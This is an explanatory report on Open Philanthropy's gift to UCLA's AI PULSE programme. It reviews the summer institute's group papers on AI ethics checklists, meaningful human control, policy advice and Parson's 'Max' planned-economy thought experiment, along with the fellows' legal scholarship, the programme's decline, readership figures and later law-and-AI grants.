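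Most of their objections would apply to any checklist for AI ethics. Checklists work in aviation because people know how an aircraft operates, how it can fail and what they want from a flight. AI developers often don't understand their own systems and goals that well. A company could give the list to its lawyers, who would look for answers they could defend later, and a regulator or judge might then accept the completed list as proof of good conduct. The group also doubted that a checklist would ever lead a company to abandon an attractive project, which any serious ethical test must sometimes do. They preferred the broader "guiding questions" in the same guidelines, because a company has to think about them.

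This criticism also applies to the scoring tool, perhaps more strongly, since a company can advertise a good score more easily than a completed checklist. But Jordan's group could partly answer the complaint about vague questions, because its questions were about observable practices. Unfortunately, the two groups had time for little more than hearing each other's progress reports, though each had what the other's draft lacked.

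The EU kept its checklist, and the expert group's later version followed pilots with more than 350 stakeholders, according to the summary page *ALTAI*. Rockwell's group was right that the guidelines would matter, since the EU's AI Act explicitly builds on them, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* explains. The group was also right to worry about companies assessing themselves. *The European Union's AI Act*, an academic chapter, argues that the law leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers without adequate oversight. However, the Act bans some uses outright, which a voluntary checklist cannot do.

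Neither group solved the underlying problem. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) found that practice still lagged behind principles, partly because the language was too abstract and there was little practical guidance. In response, they designed another tool with people in the industry.

### Human control, policy advice and social progress

McCoy, Burkell and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*. "Meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, means that a person plays more than a superficial part in what a system does. The group, which included a medical student and people with expertise in computer science and radiology, set out to explain how to achieve it in other fields, such as medicine and transport. Halfway through, after covering the boardroom windows with notes,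 they decided that they first had to explain why anyone should want it.

They found reasons both for and against keeping people involved in automated systems. People can notice unusual cases that a system's designers did not consider. Australia's automated debt system, for example, often overestimated what people with irregular incomes owed. People also make different mistakes from machines, so a pilot can catch an autopilot's error. There are also established legal ways to hold a person responsible. But people can be biased or careless, and they lose skills they seldom use. They can also make a tightly connected system less safe. If driverless cars are crossing a junction at high speed, each relying on what the others will do, a human driver who might take over at any moment makes all of them less predictable.

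The group concluded that the right balance depends on the setting. This is sensible but doesn't settle much, and the promised work on how to achieve control would have been more useful. The junction example also matters for the study of mid-range impacts, because it shows that people may have good reasons to give up control long before any machine could take it.

In *Siri Humphrey*, Armstrong, Beretta and colleagues asked whether AI could replace the policy analysts who advise ministers. The title refers to Sir Humphrey Appleby, the senior civil servant in the BBC comedy *Yes Minister*. In a survey they used, government analysts were most likely to see themselves as "synthesizers", who gather information from various sources and turn it into advice. The group thought AI could take over much of this work.

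They tried the idea on three decisions. One was whether Canada should ban the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. They expected AI to write a two-page briefing on this faster than a person could, but probably no better. More advanced data analysis would add little, because the choice was close to a simple yes or no and the government could not experiment beforehand. AI looked more useful for the other two, which were reducing waits in emergency rooms, where it could predict surges and direct patients to quieter hospitals, and planning bus services around passengers' requests.

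The group did not expect AI to replace the whole job, because advisers build support for a policy, listen to the public and earn a minister's trust. They also decide what to leave out of a briefing, and a system trained on their choices would learn their biases. The group therefore recommended that analysts use AI to extend their own work. Language models are now commonly used for the synthesis part. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a British official describes using them much as the group recommended, to monitor world news for policy ideas, with good results that still need expert review before they reach policymakers.

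The group on social progress, which included Parson and Lempert, was the most hopeful. They started from early industrial thinkers who believed that markets and new technology would make people freer and more equal, and asked what it would take for AI to do so. Most algorithms are designed to find the best result by a single measure. One of the group's suggestions was to use systems designed to find a result that is good enough across many possible futures and many people's values. They guessed that such systems would treat people more equally, though whoever builds the system still decides whose values to include.

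They also wanted AI to serve its users without regard for its developer's interests, and they saw that this would be hard to sell. Their ideas for funding it included philanthropy, open-source development and a company that exploits its patents aggressively at first but commits to giving them up on a fixed date.

The remaining groups produced lighter or more exploratory work. Jason Millar's group on navigation systems wrote a press release for Mob.ly, an imaginary app that picks the least mentally taxing route. Another group wrote short essays on what "agency" means and whether machines could have it. *AI Without Math* began a set of explanations of machine learning without mathematical notation, for readers such as journalists and judges.

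### The organisers' verdict

Parson and colleagues called the institute "a nearly ideal model", with small exceptions, for making progress on AI and society. They found the results astonishing for less than two days' work by new groups, though they also credited luck. As further evidence, they cited a second summer institute one of them convened two weeks later on the governance of geoengineering, the subject of Parson's other Open Philanthropy grant.

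They were judging their own event only weeks afterwards and had nothing to compare it with. The drafts do show that people who have just met can produce a clear argument quickly. It is less clear that this works better than giving a few of the same people several months and a small budget.

All eight groups planned to continue, so their later publications would be a fairer test. McCoy's group promised a full paper that autumn, but a Canadian web page updated in June 2024 still lists only the group's 2019 draft. In June 2026, eScholarship's AI PULSE series had no finished versions from any group. The groups intended to publish in many places, so finished work may exist elsewhere.

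It is also unclear whether the AI institute met again. GlobeNewswire's press release, *Inaugural Summer Institute explores societal impacts of artificial intelligence* (2019), suggests that the hosts hoped it would.

### "Max" and the AI-run economy

Several groups had noticed that institutions often serve purposes that nobody has written down. An army exists to defend a country, for example, but it may also give young people from poor families training and better prospects. A system that pursues only the official purpose can destroy the others. Parson met the same problem on a much larger scale in *Max* (2020), the eighteenth and last AI PULSE paper, which asked whether AI could run an economy better than markets do.

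Economists had argued about central planning for much of the twentieth century. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek held that planners could not match markets, because the information they needed was available only in the prices that emerge from trade. Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, and later argued that computers made this easy. Parson thought the argument had stalled because each side relied on guesses about future technology.

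He therefore imagined an AI, Max, that can do any calculation needed to run the economy, at no cost, but still has to obtain the data. Parson also kept the economy recognisable. People choose what to consume, goods remain scarce and so have prices, and firms still exist. Many people still work, though far fewer than today.

Parson considered three versions. "Quantity Max" sets every firm's supplies and output, as Soviet planners did. Parson rejected this version even if its calculations were perfect, because managers could still use information Max lacked to cut quality or mistreat workers. "Price Max" sets all prices and lets firms seek profits. This gives managers better incentives, but Max has to infer from data what people in a market learn through ordinary trade.

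Parson preferred "Pigovian Max", named after the tax that economists recommend for harmful side effects. Buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max then corrects it:

final price = agreed price + harm to others − benefit to others.

If a tank of fuel costs $50 and burning it does $20 of damage, the buyer pays $70. Max would also take away the extra profits that firms earn from market power.

In principle, Max could even raise taxes without preventing any worthwhile trade. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for something and the seller would accept $60. There is $40 to share, so Max can take $15 and leave both better off. A flat tax of $15 would prevent a sale with only $10 to share, but Max could take $5 from that one. But to do this, Max has to know everyone's limits in every transaction.

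This knowledge would be dangerous. Parson imagined Max taxing firms that make their workers miserable, which sounds reasonable, but then asked what would stop a government from charging people more for being grumpy or having the wrong religion.

Max also needs a goal. Parson suggested that voters or legislators could control it through four settings:

- how much to reduce inequality;
- how much weight to give the future;
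- how cautious to be about uncertain outcomes;
- how to balance consumption against other goods, such as a healthy environment.

These settings are simple enough to debate publicly. But many technical steps lie between them and the price of a loaf of bread, and anyone who could quietly influence those steps might gain enormous wealth or power. Parson considered this the biggest risk in setting Max's goal, and proposed little against it beyond vigilance, transparency and a right of appeal.

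He concluded that Pigovian Max was plausible under his assumptions, though not necessarily likely, and that it might be good or bad for people depending on the details. A government would probably not adopt it without a severe economic crisis. He was more immediately concerned that private companies were already building similar abilities for their own benefit, which could concentrate wealth and power. He called for large investments in AI designed for the public from the start, which he thought might be the paper's most radical suggestion.

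Max belongs to the middle range because it would set prices across the economy while people still chose its goals. Parson wrote that such a system would not need general or superintelligent AI. That is hard to reconcile with Max's unlimited computing power, its models of everyone's welfare and its understanding of every product's side effects. The limited forms he suggested for further study, such as a Max that only adjusts the price of capital for companies, fit the middle range better.

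Parson reissued the paper through the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, in October 2020, and defenders of free markets have since criticised it. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* counts it among three "manifestos" for an AI-controlled economy, which is an odd label because the paper is a thought experiment and Parson was undecided. IEDM's *Markets and Machines*, from a Montreal think tank, argues that nobody has yet imagined much of what people will want in future, so no machine can plan for it. This argument is good against Price Max but weaker against Pigovian Max, which lets people discover new wants by trading. Pigovian Max would still have to put a value on clean air and other things that nobody buys or sells. Human regulators already have to do this, and Parson admitted that their methods are crude.

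## The fellows, and the programme after 2020

Parson and Re had planned to hire two fellows, and at least two people held the post. Alicia Solow-Niederman was a fellow from 2017 to 2019, and Elana Zeide was one by early 2019. Ryan McCarl was probably a third. Everand's short biography, *Ryan McCarl*, describes him as a research fellow in AI law and policy at UCLA, but it has no dates and does not mention PULSE.

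The fellows published their most substantial work in law reviews. This work is not among the 18 papers on the AI PULSE website, so those papers alone are an incomplete basis for judging the gift.

### Robot judges

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman asked how people's idea of justice would change once AI helped to decide court cases. The *Stanford Technology Law Review* published the article while Solow-Niederman was still a fellow. The gift very probably supported the article, since Re led the project and Solow-Niederman held its fellowship.

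Lawyers often assume that when a new technology arrives, the law adjusts its rules. Re and Solow-Niederman called this "rule updating". They thought technology also changes what people want from the law, which they called "value updating".

They were interested in two ideals of justice. Under "equitable justice", a judge uses discretion to fit the decision to the person. Under "codified justice", an official applies the same procedure to the facts of every case. Most legal systems mix the two. American courts and agencies already practised some codified justice through the federal sentencing guidelines and the tables used for disability benefits.

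Re and Solow-Niederman expected AI to shift the mix toward codified justice, mainly because running a program once more costs almost nothing, while a careful hearing takes a judge's time. The shift could then reinforce itself. Suppose two thieves have the same criminal record, and a judge gives one a lighter sentence because that thief looks after a sick parent. People used to human judges may see this as mercy, but after ten years of sentencing software they may see it as favouritism, which would strengthen the case for more software.

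They had four main worries about this. People might not understand the decisions. Heavy reliance on data might make it harder to criticise the system as a whole or to let its rules develop. Citizens might feel alienated from courts that needed people less, and they might lose faith in the law and even in democratic government.

The article discusses four responses. Courts could experiment with AI without committing themselves to it, programmers could try to build discretion into the software, humans and machines could divide the work, and the government could support public systems that compete with private ones. Re and Solow-Niederman thought a larger government role in shaping the market was the most promising single response, but they wanted to combine it with others. A division of work between humans and machines may not last, because the cost savings that bring software into minor cases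 are also a reason to use it in serious ones.

Michael Madison reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend work they like. He praised its clarity but found little of the material fully new. He also applied its ideas to video review in football. Video generally settles whether a ball crossed the line, but the referee watches it and makes the final decision on a possible penalty or sending-off. Madison pointed out that referees have long used these decisions to do justice as well as to apply the rules, and that video may push them toward codified justice.

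Researchers could also use the football example to test the article's main prediction, by asking people what they value in a referee, or a judge, before and after the machines arrive. Without such evidence, value updating is a plausible but unconfirmed idea about how attitudes change.

Five years later, in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) asked how generative AI might change the opinions in which judges explain their decisions. Re predicted in the abstract that opinions would become cheaper and more widely available, and often "zestier, more diverse, and less deliberative". This is rather different from the standardised justice discussed in 2019, but both could happen. A court could reach more uniform decisions and explain them in livelier prose, though readers might then find it harder to tell how much thought a judge had given to a case.

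### Governing AI through its data

*Administering Artificial Intelligence* (Solow-Niederman, 2020) has the clearest link to the gift. Solow-Niederman wrote in the opening note that she had drafted it as a PULSE fellow, and thanked Parson and Re for their "substantive engagement and tireless support". She did not mention Open Philanthropy, but UCLA had said that the gift would pay for these fellowships. The idea may have come from elsewhere, since she credited conversations with Urs Gasser, a scholar of technology law, with inspiring the project.

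In the article, Solow-Niederman doubted that government agencies could regulate AI as they regulate medicines or pollution, because AI is fast, complex and unpredictable, and large private firms have far more money and expertise than the agencies that would oversee them. An agency that covers one industry will also reach the limits of its authority. Some scholars had therefore proposed a new body, such as an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the American drug regulator. Solow-Niederman thought this would be of limited use, because a new agency would face the same technology and the same imbalance of expertise.

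A technical choice inside a company can also regulate people's behaviour without any legislature voting on it. If a social media company changes how it ranks posts, for example, it changes what millions of people read. Solow-Niederman warned that AI was heading for an era of "private governance", in which companies make such decisions and the public has no say.

Her remedy was to regulate the data that developers use to build AI, as well as the results. This would let the public influence a system before it reaches the market, and would give regulators something more definite to work on than "AI", which Parson and his colleagues had found hard to define.

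Marchant shared Solow-Niederman's doubts about ordinary regulation but put his hopes in better voluntary codes. From her point of view, a code that companies write for themselves could be part of the problem. She better explained why it matters who makes the rules, but Marchant's proposals required less from a reluctant Congress.

Her approach also has a practical weakness. Data is easy to copy, and developers have trained large language models on huge amounts of text from the public web. A rule on data works best if it takes effect before the data has spread, so it faces Collingridge's dilemma about controlling a technology early.

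Solow-Niederman wrote a third article in this period, *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (2019), with Guy Van den Broeck and YooJung Choi. According to her CV, she and Van den Broeck presented it at a PULSE workshop on AI and law enforcement in March 2019, so PULSE at least gave them an audience. PULSE held this workshop in addition to its two large meetings on AI in 2018 and 2019.

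### Zeide, McCarl and the fellows' careers

The other fellows' articles are harder to connect to the gift. In *The Silicon Ceiling* (2023), Zeide argues that automated assessments and hiring tools perpetuate bias and put an invisible barrier in front of some people, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Elana Zeide*. The subject overlaps with AI PULSE's work, but the publication date alone doesn't show whether she began the article at UCLA.

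McCarl (2021), in *The Limits of Law and AI*, asked how much of lawyers' work computers could do in the medium term. He expected AI to improve legal research and help people make decisions, but thought it unlikely to replace traditional legal work or otherwise transform the practice of law. He was much more sceptical than Re and Solow-Niederman, who had treated robot judges as plausible and perhaps imminent. McCarl wrote in March 2021, before ChatGPT, and his scepticism has held up poorly. By 2024, Re wrote that generative AI was "already beginning to alter legal practice".

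The fellowship was Solow-Niederman's first academic post after law school. She then clerked for a federal judge, held a fellowship at Harvard and taught at the University of Iowa. Since August 2023 she has been an associate professor at George Washington University, where she teaches a course on AI law and policy. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024), she argued that lawsuits over AI could complement public regulation. Her CV lists another AI article, for the *Stanford Law Review* in 2026, and an August 2023 consultation with OpenAI on regulating frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

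Zeide became an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska and still writes about AI, privacy and education. McCarl left full-time academic work. He is a founding partner of the law firm Rushing McCarl and teaches part-time at Loyola Law School.

Two of the three fellows became law professors who work on AI, which is a good result for a small fellowship programme. It is unclear how much of this the gift caused. Solow-Niederman had spent three years before law school at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and as a law student she won a *Yale Law Journal* essay competition with a paper on data breaches. She might well have become a scholar of technology law anyway. But the fellowship gave her two years to write about AI when far fewer law schools were hiring people to do so.

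### How AI PULSE faded

eScholarship lists no papers in the AI PULSE series after *Max*, but UCLA does not seem to have announced an end to the project. In August 2026, UCLA Law's page for PULSE still described AI PULSE in the present tense and listed Zeide as its fellow, although she had long since moved to Nebraska.

By then UCLA's main work on AI and law was at the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, which Re and the engineering professor John Villasenor had led when it opened in 2020. The institute covered autonomous vehicles, robotics and digital media as well as AI. Its donors included the philanthropist Brad Jones and the Troesh Family Foundation, according to UCLA Law. Their grant came to about $2 million a year, four times the yearly value of Open Philanthropy's gift if UCLA spent that gift over three years.

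The institute took on much of AI PULSE's work and looks like its successor, but it was not simply the same project renamed. The UCLA Samueli School of Engineering lists AI PULSE separately, as one of several related UCLA programmes. The institute has advertised its own full-time, two-year fellowship, and in 2023 Solow-Niederman spoke at one of its online events, on technical standards for AI.

It is unclear whether the gift helped bring about the larger institute. AI PULSE gave Re experience of running an AI programme and showed that UCLA could attract outside money for the subject. But the institute's donors may have had their own reasons for funding it, and Villasenor was already teaching a course on digital technologies and the Constitution at UCLA. An account from one of the donors would help to settle the question.

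After moving to Virginia, Re spent 2024–25 as a visiting professor at Harvard and then joined its permanent faculty, according to Harvard Law School. The institute continued without him, and UCLA School of Law's *Engage With ITLP* names Julia Powles as executive director, with Villasenor and the law professor Mark McKenna as faculty co-directors. The school's *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution* calls the institute "a main driver" of its work on AI. PULSE has returned to something like its original work, and the school's technology law page now describes it as a programme on new technologies and admissible evidence.

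Parson stayed at UCLA, working mainly on the environment. He discussed AI PULSE and the longer-term consequences of AI on the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You, which introduced him as the project's director. He seems to have published little or nothing substantial on AI since *Max* in 2020. His biographies differ on whether he still studies it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Edward Parson* includes AI among the disruptive technologies he studies, but *Ted Parson*, on Legal Planet, an environmental law blog he contributes to, leaves it out.

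Of the project's two leaders, Re left the university and Parson worked mostly on climate. The fellows had only two-year posts. The project might have survived Re's departure if Parson had kept writing about AI.

### Readers and citations

The papers still have readers, though not many. They drew 1,378 requests in the first four months of 2025, according to eScholarship's *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)*. Marchant's paper on soft law received 557 of those requests (40%), and Lempert's paper on two possible futures received nine.

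A request can mean only that someone opened a web page. eScholarship's *Breakdown by Item for September through December, 2024* separates page views from downloads:

| Paper | Requests | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| "Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence | 595 | 79 |
| AI & Agency | 117 | 25 |
| Introduction to the 2019 Summer Institute | 104 | 7 |
| Introduction to the 2018 workshop papers | 77 | 14 |
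| Max | 55 | 18 |
| Creating a Tool to Reproducibly Estimate the Ethical Impact of AI | 55 | 13 |
| The other 12 papers | 343 | 76 |
| Total | 1,346 | 232 |

Only about 17% of the requests were downloads. Nobody downloaded the group paper on the European Commission's ethics checklist in those four months. Including the 1,564 requests that eScholarship recorded from May to August 2024, the series drew about 4,300 requests in a year, or roughly 12 a day across all 18 papers. These figures are approximate and leave out anyone who read the papers on the AI PULSE website. They also begin more than four years after most of the papers came out, so they could easily miss the period of greatest interest.

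Some readers came from the websites of organisations that matter for AI policy. In early 2025, eScholarship recorded 23 visits to the *AI PULSE Papers* from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy organisation, and 22 from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that both sites linked to the series.

Citations are better evidence, and the law review articles did well by this measure. Crootof cited Re and Solow-Niederman in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019) when discussing how courts might combine human and AI judges. Volokh thanked Re for a conversation that helped prompt *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), an essay on AI judges, and thanked Parson and Solow-Niederman for their comments. Some of this influence was among people who knew each other. Solow-Niederman thanked Crootof for comments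 on *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, and Volokh was a colleague on the UCLA faculty.

A few policy documents also cite the fellows' work, according to Solow-Niederman's CV. In June 2024, a New York City Bar working group cited *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* in a report on AI in the state's courts. This is the clearest case of work from the fellowship period reaching people who advise on policy, though a citation does not mean the article changed their advice.

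Solow-Niederman's most prominent policy citations are for *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, an article she published three years after leaving UCLA. The US Federal Trade Commission cited it in 2022 while considering rules on commercial surveillance and data security, and two law professors cited it in testimony to Senate committees in 2023 and 2024. At most, the gift contributed to this work by helping to start her career.

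### Later grants for law and AI

Open Philanthropy continued to fund legal research on AI, in smaller amounts. It recommended three grants to the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that later became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). According to Open Philanthropy, the largest was $170,000 in general support for legal research intended to reduce existential risks from AI and biological threats, and another, of $75,000, paid for a summer research fellowship in law and AI. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* dates the fellowship grant to August 2023.

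The third grant had less to do with AI. According to Open Philanthropy, it was $34,000 for research on lawsuits in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention or AI safety. Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project* dates it to February 2023. The three grants total $279,000, less than a fifth of the UCLA gift.

Like the UCLA plan, the summer fellowship paid for early-career researchers to spend time on AI and the law. But Open Philanthropy had chosen a grantee whose stated purpose was to reduce existential risk, a subject Parson and his colleagues had decided not to focus on. LawAI has since published research on "law-following AI" (AI agents designed to obey the law) and planned to study in 2026 policies that would keep governments' options open while the future of AI is uncertain. These subjects are closer to Open Philanthropy's original concerns than most of the AI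 PULSE papers were.

Open Philanthropy did not mention UCLA in its descriptions of the three grants, and it does not appear to have published any review of the gift. It may have learned from UCLA to look for lawyers who share its worry about catastrophe, but it also had more choice by 2023. The Legal Priorities Project did not exist in 2017, when a funder who wanted legal research on advanced AI had to persuade professors from other fields to take it up.
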